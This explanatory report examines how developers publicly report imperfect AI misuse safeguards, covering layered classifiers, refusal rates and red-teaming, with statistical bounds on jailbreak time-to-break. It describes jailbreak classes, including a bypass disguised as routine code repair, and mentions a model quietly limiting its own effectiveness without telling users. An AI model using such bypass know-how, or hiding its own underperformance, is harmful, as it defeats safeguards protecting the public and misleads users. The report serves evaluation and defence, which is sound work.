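# What honest public reporting of imperfect AI misuse safeguards would look like

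## What are AI misuse safeguards, and in what sense are they imperfect?

An AI misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop users from getting seriously harmful help from an AI model. Developers worry most about help with biological and chemical weapons and with attacks on computer systems. The same ability is often both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software for its security team can also find them for a thief. Developers therefore release models with such abilities and add safeguards against the worst uses.

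The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests frontier models and their safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards stop people who already have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working as new attacks appear.

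Every such barrier lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to people who try to get around its safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are the main example below because the company has described their safeguards at length.

### One harmful request, layer by layer

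Suppose a user asks a hosted model to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so every message passes through equipment the developer controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes most of the steps in handling such a request.

Access limits apply before the user types anything. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, which is open to everyone and heavily safeguarded, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted organisations. It kept that split in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), with separate verification programmes for the life sciences and for cybersecurity. Vetting can fail if an applicant lies or someone steals an approved account. A developer may know very little about ordinary users. In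 June 2026, for example, Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

The request then goes through classifiers, automated systems that sort traffic into allowed and blocked. In Fable 5.1 they work in two stages. A probe, which is a lightweight detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model examines what the probe passes on, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. One reason for this design is that classifiers that read text can add significant delay and computing expense, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes. Classifiers can check the user's request or the model's output, so an innocent-looking question may still trigger one once the model starts to answer.

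On most interfaces, when classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 would, but this holds only for requests that the classifiers block.

If the classifiers don't flag a harmful request, the model may still decline it. Refusal training uses feedback from human or AI raters to teach a model not to answer such requests. Anthropic tested this layer in Fable 5.1 with the production classifiers switched off, using single messages in seven languages across 16 policy areas. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), and to 99.53% on the company's consumer site, where the prompt includes safety instructions. It therefore failed on about one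 request in 20 in the first setting and one in 200 in the second. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged the harm but included some procedural detail. In longer conversations, the model also sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

Monitoring happens after the model has answered. For Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests and that no single message would reveal. If reviewers find such an attack, the developer can ban the account, but by then the user has the answer and may come back under another name or move to another company's model.

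The last safeguard is patching weaknesses after they are reported. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's suspension until July 1. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Such a patch addresses the reported weakness but may leave others open. This one also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

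Developers call the stacking of such layers "defence in depth". *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, depicts the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. How much protection a second layer adds therefore depends on how often it misses the same requests as the first. If each layer misses one harmful request in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when they miss the same requests.

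*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors and found that each was between 1.1 and 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refuses as one it answers. Combining monitors helped little when the combination was held to the same false-alarm rate. The main test used an openly available Google model and research monitors, so the numbers do not transfer to Fable. They are still a good reason to distrust any estimate that multiplies the failure rates of separate layers as if the layers failed independently.

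Most of these safeguards work only when the developer hosts the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and then modify and run it without the developer's oversight. Classifiers on the developer's servers, account monitoring and bans don't apply to that copy.

### The safety margin

A classifier produces a false negative when it lets a harmful request through and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. Usually, the classifier scores each exchange by how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Because most traffic is harmless, even a small false positive rate affects many requests. A rate of 1% blocks 10,000 of every million benign requests.

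In some fields, harmful and harmless requests look alike, so no threshold can block all the harmful ones and allow all the harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Sophisticated attackers exploit this by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers work like penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign use includes debugging and fixing known flaws. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two categories. It also deliberately added a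 "safety margin" by having them block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones. A request therefore has to look very clearly safe to get through, and a harmful request that looks somewhat milder than it is should still be blocked.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch and expected users to find it frustrating. At release, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026). Most users never met a block, but biologists had almost every biology question diverted to a weaker model, a difference the average didn't show. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut those diversions by about 85% in its own tests. It reported that the new version still generally triggered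 on harmful and dual-use research requests, but didn't give a figure for how often.

The trade-off applies only to a given classifier and a given set of rules. Fable 5.1 also has a wide margin, but it blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. This is partly because Anthropic changed its policy and now lets the general model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anyone who compares false-positive rates across two releases needs to know whether the definition of "harmless" changed between them.

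### Jailbreaks and the search for them

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they yield because of the safety margin. A minor jailbreak obtains only material within that margin, which was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain, because the attacker doesn't have to start again for each task.

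Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in the minor group, reasoning that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. The boundaries between groups are open to dispute, and Anthropic has an interest in where they are drawn. SecurityWeek reported that the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the posts showed no jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help towards high-risk activities. This definition is stricter than the company's own category of minor jailbreaks implies, so the hacker and the company could both be describing the same screenshots accurately.

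The threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal" also varies. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, defines a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Three weeks later, the company described it as one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. A technique that works on two-thirds of dangerous requests would meet the later definition but arguably not the earlier one. A report of "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless the tester states the threshold.

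Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard in order to measure or improve it. Developers do it themselves, hire specialist firms, and give access to government bodies such as AISI. Developers can also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Before Fable 5's launch, participants in an external bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, while AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. These results are compatible because a failed search shows only that those searchers could not easily find a jailbreak, not that none exists.

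Developers usually publish results of this kind in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Developers also correct these cards after release. For example, Anthropic (2026) changed the rating of one risk in the Fable 5 card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the text, and recorded the change in a changelog. A quotation from a system card should therefore include the date of the version quoted.

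### Why a breakable safeguard can still protect

Two safeguards can both have jailbreaks and still give very different protection. In testing, a beginner might get past one in ten minutes with a prompt copied from a forum, while a team of specialists might need weeks to get past the other and set off hundreds of alerts with their failed attempts.

The second safeguard deters attackers who have an easier tool, because they will use that instead. It also slows attackers down, which gives the developer time to find the weakness and patch it, and it can expose them, since each blocked attempt can leave a record attached to an account. Anthropic says it wants any remaining jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This protection is a matter of degree, and it depends on the attacker's skill, money and patience as much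 as on the safeguard.

Making jailbreaks hard to find offers less protection once someone publishes one, because others can then copy it with little effort until the developer patches it. Detection helps most against attackers who need many exchanges, such as those running a long hacking campaign, and much less when a single answer supplies the missing piece of a weapon.

### Who reads a safeguard report

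Ordinary users mainly need to know what the system blocks and when it has done so. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card that the model would limit its own effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models without telling users. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the outcry that followed and Anthropic's apology, after which the company made the measure visible. According to Anthropic's help pages, users of Fable 5 and 5.1 can turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation and they can edit the message and retry.

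False positives matter more to business customers, because a blocked request may interrupt a product they sell. These customers also need to know how much privacy they lose to monitoring, since the 30-day retention rule covers their traffic even when it reaches the model through other companies' platforms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the Fable 5.1 launch, with its new safeguards for enterprises, as a possible playbook in which a more intelligent model is no longer enough and companies must also address customers' concerns.

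Regulators need evidence that they can check and compare. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Fable 5's safeguards directly. Anthropic says governments lack an agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, and it is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Other developers also have an interest in evidence they can check and compare, partly because a weakness in one company's classifier may exist in their own.

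Attackers also read these reports, and they learn where to focus their effort when a report identifies the weakest layer. They may go elsewhere if it shows that experts worked for months without success. AISI recommends that developers share the full justification for their safeguards with relevant third parties for critique, and publish a version that may be redacted.

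## What does a pass-or-fail claim leave out?

Developers often sum up a model's safeguards in a single judgement. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". In November, Anthropic said that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable 5.2 to all users. In each case, the developer was reporting a decision to release. Readers need figures to know how often a safeguard fails or how long it would withstand a skilled attacker. Developers differ in which of these figures they publish.

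### What recent documents report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of jailbreak attacks that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by AI models instructed to attack earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check whether the model had only learned to resist familiar attacks.

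In a second test, the attackers could adapt over several turns. OpenAI gave them a limited number of attempts and passed the model only if it resisted every one. This test is much harder to pass because, if attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them would resist 100 in a row only about 37% of the time.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. OpenAI adds classifiers in production, so the remaining 8.5% for Astra isn't necessarily the share of such attacks that would succeed against the product. OpenAI also cautions in the system card that older models score badly on its fixed prompts partly because attackers designed those prompts to beat them.

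OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra ten weeks later, on November 17. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that it changed how readily the new models refuse high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance get worse. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI reported this plainly. OpenAI released both generations, so a reader who saw only the release decisions would not know that resistance had worsened between them.

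An outside test of the same underlying model found a larger gap. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risk, tested it with full production safeguards, with the biology classifiers switched off, and with no biology safeguards at all (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One benchmark measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. GPT-6.2 Astra refused every such request with production safeguards on. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1%, whereas previous pre-release models had refused all of them.

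SecureBio told OpenAI on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers. A pass-or-fail test of the finished product would have recorded a pass both before and after that repair. But in the early version, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection on this task, so anyone who got past them would have reached a model that rarely refused. SecureBio points out that developers may also disable classifiers for trusted customers. The 2.1% figure also needs explanation, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then kept helping. That is safer than full compliance, but the user might still be able to apply the method to the original input.

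Anthropic has published more about who tested its safeguards and for how long. It issued its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* three days after Fable 5's launch, when a US government order had forced it to withdraw the model. The statement said that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and internal teams had spent "thousands of hours in total" red-teaming the safeguards. It also described the class of bypass behind the order, a request presented as routine code repair.

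In September, Anthropic reported in the Fable 5.1 card that it had no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", a phrase that fits the draft severity scale it had published in July. Readers can't compare this with the June claim of "no universal jailbreak" without knowing how the two categories overlap.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they sort dangers differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and harmful manipulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the same three areas plus machine learning research. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If all three companies declared their risks acceptable, each claim would cover a different set of risks.

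The table gives an example of each kind of information. The last column lists what a reader could not work out from that item alone.

| Kind of information | Source and model | What it reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester hours | Anthropic, Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours of bug bounty without a universal jailbreak | How many people took part and how skilled they were |
| Who tested | Anthropic, Fable 5 | US government, AISI, private organisations, internal teams | How long each of them spent |
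| Success rate | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Model refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests | The rate with classifiers running |
| Bypass class | Anthropic, Fable 5 | Request presented as routine code repair | What else the same technique would unlock |
| Fix | SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | Refusals without classifiers rose from 2.1% to 100% on one benchmark | Whether the new refusals survive a jailbreak |
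| Verdict | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks | What result would have been insufficient |

### The launch claim for Fable 5

Anthropic's claim about the bug bounty is more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict because it includes how much effort participants spent. Anthropic made the claim in the cybersecurity part of the launch announcement, so it shouldn't be read as evidence about the biology safeguards. Anthropic didn't say there how many people took part, what they could earn, or how the hours were divided among them. It put the fuller evaluation of its safeguards in the system card.

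The claim also covers only universal jailbreaks. Participants could have found dozens of narrow ones and it would still be true. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 12 statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually.

A study from the same month suggests how vulnerable models can be to attacks other than universal jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. There were hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study concluded that the remaining weaknesses were larger than they appear in aggregate figures. This is compatible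 with Anthropic's claim, since a model can fail in many narrow ways even if no single technique works nearly everywhere.

How much does an empty search of 1,000 hours establish? Suppose testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The probability of finding none in T hours is then

P(none) = e^(−λT).

The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a search of T hours would find nothing only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/T. Because ln(20) is about 2.996, the bound is roughly 3/T, which statisticians call the "rule of three". For 1,000 hours, the bound is about 0.003 discoveries per hour. The average time-to-break is the inverse of the rate, so its lower bound is about 334 hours.

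That number is a lower bound, so the true average could be 5,000 hours, or there could be no universal jailbreak to find. But the result is also compatible with an average of 334 hours, in which case half of all attackers would succeed within about 231 hours and one in ten within about 35. Ten people each working a 40-hour week would then have roughly a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. "No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours" could therefore describe a safeguard that a small, competent team would probably break in a week.

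The same rule applies when testers count attempts instead of hours. If a model fails on none of n independent requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. At launch, Anthropic reported that an unnamed partner had sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model had complied with none. The announcement doesn't include the number of requests. The bound would be about 3% for 100 requests and about 0.1% for 3,000. Either bound would apply only to requests like those tested, which were single messages that used public techniques or none.

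### The assumptions behind 334 hours

The calculation counts every hour as new searching, but bounty participants read the same forums and tend to start with the same ideas. If an average of four people tried each idea, 1,000 hours of work contained only about 250 hours of distinct searching, and the supported average falls to 83 hours.

Skill matters even more. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 hours came from people as good as the attackers a developer most fears. For those attackers, the bounty is a 50-hour test and supports an average of only about 17 hours. AISI's early progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests such differences are real. The calculation also leaves out partial progress, so a search that ended one step short of a universal jailbreak counts the same as one that got nowhere.

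Attackers also probably don't find jailbreaks at a constant rate, because they learn as they work. If a universal jailbreak takes 60 hours of groundwork, 100 people who spend ten hours each will never find one, but one person who keeps going for two weeks might. How the hours are divided among attackers therefore matters as much as the total. Automation also makes hours harder to compare, because someone directing AI attackers can make far more attempts in an hour than someone typing prompts by hand.

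A bounty that leaves out bans and monitoring can err in the other direction, by underestimating how long an attack on the live service would take. Bounty participants have permission to attack, so they can usually fail repeatedly without losing their accounts. The service may ban a real attacker after a few blocked attempts, forcing them to start again.

The result also applies only to the system as it was during the test, and Anthropic has changed Fable's safeguards several times since. The new classifier in July made the system stricter and the retrained biology classifier in August made it more permissive, so nobody can tell from the June testing hours alone whether today's safeguards are stronger or weaker than the ones the bounty tested.

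The meaning of "universal" also changed within days of the launch. On June 12, Anthropic used the word for a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A technique that opened up most hacking tasks but left the biology safeguards intact would clearly count as universal under that definition, but arguably not under the one in the launch announcement. The announcement also limited one of its null results to "long-form agentic tasks", in which the model works through many steps on its own. Hours spent under different definitions can't simply be added together, which is a reason for caution about the "thousands of hours in total".

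A search of usage records is weaker evidence than a bounty. After a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic searched recent traffic and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such a search can't give a success rate, because it doesn't count serious attempts, and it is most likely to miss jailbreaks that also escape monitoring. The company also pointed out that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs in the hacker's screenshots. When a system passes blocked requests to a weaker model, outside testers need to record which model answered.

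In September, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment chapter of its GPT-6 Astra card: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The chapter is about how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, but the caution would also suit any red-teaming that finds no failures.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers trial

Anthropic had run a similar test before, and that time the public could repeat it. In early 2025, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues described the company's new classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content, and had AI models generate training examples from it. They then used those examples to train one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers.

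The company tested a prototype in a bug bounty that lasted about two months. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them. By the company's estimate, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, this implies an average time-to-break of at least about 1,000 hours, under the same generous assumptions as before.

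Anthropic could not sell the prototype because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the researchers built a second version. This version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation per answer. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against an unguarded model and 4.4% against a guarded one. However, the headline null result came from 3,000 hours of testing the prototype, not the version with practical running costs.

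Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons that the safeguards were supposed to block. The company counted 339 participants and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a technique that Anthropic called borderline universal, and the other two used several jailbreaks.

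The two results are quite consistent, though many readers would take them as a pass followed by a fail. If the true rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a bounty of 3,000 hours would have found none about 44% of the time, and a bounty of 1,000 hours, the length reported for Fable 5, about 76% of the time. So 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is what one should usually expect even from a safeguard that a few hundred motivated people could break within a week.

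The same calculation works when a test finds a jailbreak. With one success, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 4.74/T instead of 3/T, so one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours supports an average time-to-break of at least about 780 hours. Even the harsh choice of counting all four winners leaves about 404 hours. Both figures are higher than the 334 hours that Fable 5's clean result supports. This doesn't mean the 2025 safeguards were stronger, because the tasks, testers and models differed. But a reader who saw only "jailbroken" and "not jailbroken" would rank the two pieces of evidence in the wrong order.

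Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It uses essentially the same two-stage screening that later protected Fable 5.1, and it examines each answer together with the preceding conversation, since text that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply. Anthropic reported that the new design needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier doing the same job, and that it refused 0.05% of real traffic. The new system underwent more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The prototype underwent more, so reporting only the hours would make the successor look less thoroughly proven.

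### The case for a verdict

However detailed the evidence is, a developer must eventually turn it into a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model. Company safety policies are designed to work this way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards, and sets out procedures for detecting when a model reaches one. This kind of rule is easy to enforce because a regulator can check whether the model reached such a level and whether the required safeguards were in place, without first deciding how worrying a 91.5% refusal rate is.

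Thresholds also let a company act before the evidence is complete. In July 2025, OpenAI had no definitive proof that ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, had high biological capability. The company still classified the product at that level, which triggered the corresponding safeguards. If it had waited for a precise estimate of the danger, it might have released the product with weaker protection.

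Numbers can also mislead. "At least 334 hours" sounds like a measurement, but it depends on assumptions that are partly false and that few readers will check. An honest statement like "we judge this good enough, and here is who disagreed" might inform the public better than such a precise figure.

These are good arguments for having a threshold, but they depend on the developer fixing it in advance and telling people what it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raised this about a threshold for Fable 5.2's biological capability. Anthropic had asked teams of experts to work on difficult research problems with Mythos 5.2, the unrestricted version of the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz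 agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it. The same question applies to "robust enough for a general release." Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard passed easily or barely, or whether the developer would have called any result a pass.

A developer could define the threshold in terms of attacker effort. For example, it could promise to release a model only if the evidence supported, with 95% confidence, an average time-to-break of at least 1,000 hours for testers of a stated skill. That would take about 3,000 hours of testing if the testers found no universal jailbreak, or about 4,700 hours if they found one. The decision would still be a yes or a no, and a regulator could check it. A single discovery would no longer be enough to turn a pass into a fail, which matters to a company that expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

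## How can safeguard strength be measured in attacker time?

Burglars can open any safe with enough time, so buyers compare safes by how long they resist. UL, an American company that tests products for safety, rates burglary-resistant safes in minutes. A TL-15 safe must withstand 15 minutes of attack with hand tools, electric drills and devices that apply pressure. TL-30 doubles the time and adds power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. UL's testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hand-sized hole through the door or front face. They study the manufacturer's drawings beforehand and count only the time they spend working on the safe.

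A safe's rating in minutes matters because burglars rarely have unlimited time. A TL-15 safe protects a jeweller well if an alarm brings the police within ten minutes, but poorly if the shop has no alarm and is empty all weekend. Monitoring plays the same role as the alarm for an AI model. Suppose the developer has a 20% chance of noticing and permanently shutting out an attacker during each hour of jailbreak attempts. An attacker who needs ten minutes will then succeed about 96% of the time (0.8 to the power of 1/6) and one who needs seven hours about 21% of the time (0.8 to the power of 7), whereas both would always succeed without monitoring.

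Once a jailbreak is published, later attackers can use it without searching for their own, so a time-to-break measurement applies only to the person who found it. Safes are different, because after one burglar opens a TL-15 safe, a second still needs the tools and 15 minutes to open another.

### Scoring effort as well as time

Minutes mean little without the people and tools behind them. UL handles this by fixing the tools in advance. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, lets them vary and scores them instead. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and rate the "attack potential" each one requires, which is roughly what this field calls attacker effort. They add up points for five factors. In version 3.1 of the method, the points are:

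| Factor | Grades and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
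| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; made to order 7; several kinds made to order 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what a developer shares with partners under a confidentiality agreement, and "critical" knowledge is what only a few of its staff have. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies of it the attack uses up. A total of 0 to 9 points means an attacker needs only "basic" potential, 10 to 13 means "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and 25 or more "beyond high". The easiest attack that works determines how resistant the product is.

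Suppose an expert spends three weeks finding a universal jailbreak of a hosted model. She uses public information and an ordinary laptop, and she goes through 20 accounts because the developer keeps banning her. Three weeks counts as "one month" (4 points), and her expertise adds 6 points. The public information and laptop add none. The standard has no rule for user accounts, but if each one counts as a copy of the product, her window of opportunity is "moderate" (4 points), because she needed fewer than 100 copies for less than a month. The total is 14, just inside the moderate band.

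Now suppose the developer hires her to do the same job as a tester. She receives the exact wording of its blocking rules, which is sensitive knowledge (7). Nobody bans her (0), and she finishes within a day (0). With 6 points for expertise, the total is 13. The time fell from three weeks to a day, but the score fell by only one point because inside knowledge replaced the extra time. If she then publishes the prompt, a layman can copy it in minutes and the score falls to 0.

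Smart card evaluators deal with that last step by scoring each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it from instructions. The same split would suit jailbreaks. The point values are harder to apply to AI because they rest on committee judgement. Two months of work, sensitive inside knowledge and made-to-order equipment each score 7 points, which implies that they are equally hard to obtain. The time scale is too coarse for AI, since everything up to a day scores 0 and most of the times AISI has measured so far are shorter than that.

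### AISI's timings

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. AISI's staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's rules. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would.

The report's main timing comparison is between two leading systems, released six months apart, that AISI doesn't name. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second. Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, and the two finished attacks worked about equally well. AISI stopped timing when an attack got the model to comply with a high share of requests it had been trained to refuse. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier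 AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance may not reflect risk, because an answer can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

The two times measure different tasks. On the first system, the expert spent ten minutes finding and applying a publicly known weakness, which smart-card evaluators would call repeating an attack. On the second, the expert spent seven hours developing a new jailbreak, which they would call finding one. Whoever first discovered the public weakness may also have needed hours. And if someone had posted a jailbreak for the second system the day before the test, AISI might have recorded minutes there too. The comparison still shows a real improvement, since attackers can look up public weaknesses as easily as AISI can. But some of the 40-fold rise may come from the second developer blocking known attacks rather than making new ones harder to find.

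Luck also affects a comparison based on one time per system. Suppose, as in the calculation for null results, that testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate λ. If two safeguards are equally strong, the chance that the second takes at least k times as long as the first is

P(T₂ ≥ kT₁) = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) · e^(−λkt) dt = 1/(k + 1).

Either safeguard could be the slower one to break, so the chance that two equally strong safeguards differ by a factor of k or more is 2/(k + 1). Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which gives 2/43, or just under 5%. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for AISI's result, but a single pair of times can show this only when the gap is about that large. Two equally strong safeguards would differ by a factor of ten or more about 18% of the time, and by a factor of two or more about 67% of the time. A report that one model took six hours to break and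 another took seven is very weak evidence that the second is stronger, unless many testers produced those times.

AISI found that times also differ greatly within a single model, with experts needing much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other malicious requests. One reason is that developers build some monitors for a single category of harm, so other categories have fewer layers of defense. Another is that developers can block a category more aggressively if it has few harmless uses. Even within one category, AISI found that some malicious requests got an answer without a jailbreak. A seven-hour figure for biology therefore doesn't describe the whole model, and a developer that quotes only its best-defended domain will make its safeguards look stronger than they are overall.

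Differences between developers are just as large. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others resisted specialists for many hours. The research group FAR.AI found a similar divide when it measured the cost of attacks in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that two of four leading models could be broken for under $300 each, while the other two withstood the attacks. In its own tests, AISI very quickly broke open-weight models, which attackers can modify and run without the developer's monitors.

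More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI analysed data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, and found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. It concluded that safeguard strength depends mostly on how much a developer invests in building and testing defences. Buyers therefore can't use a model's capability to infer how long its safeguards would take to break, so someone has to measure that time.

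### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's more recent timings concern cybersecurity, and OpenAI published them in its system cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, from spring 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acted over many turns.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and AISI didn't establish how long the final one would last. OpenAI also reported that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testers, but blocking known attacks doesn't show how long someone would need to find a new one.

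OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI tried again. In every round up to publication, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks, whereas some jailbreaks confuse a model so much that its help becomes useless.

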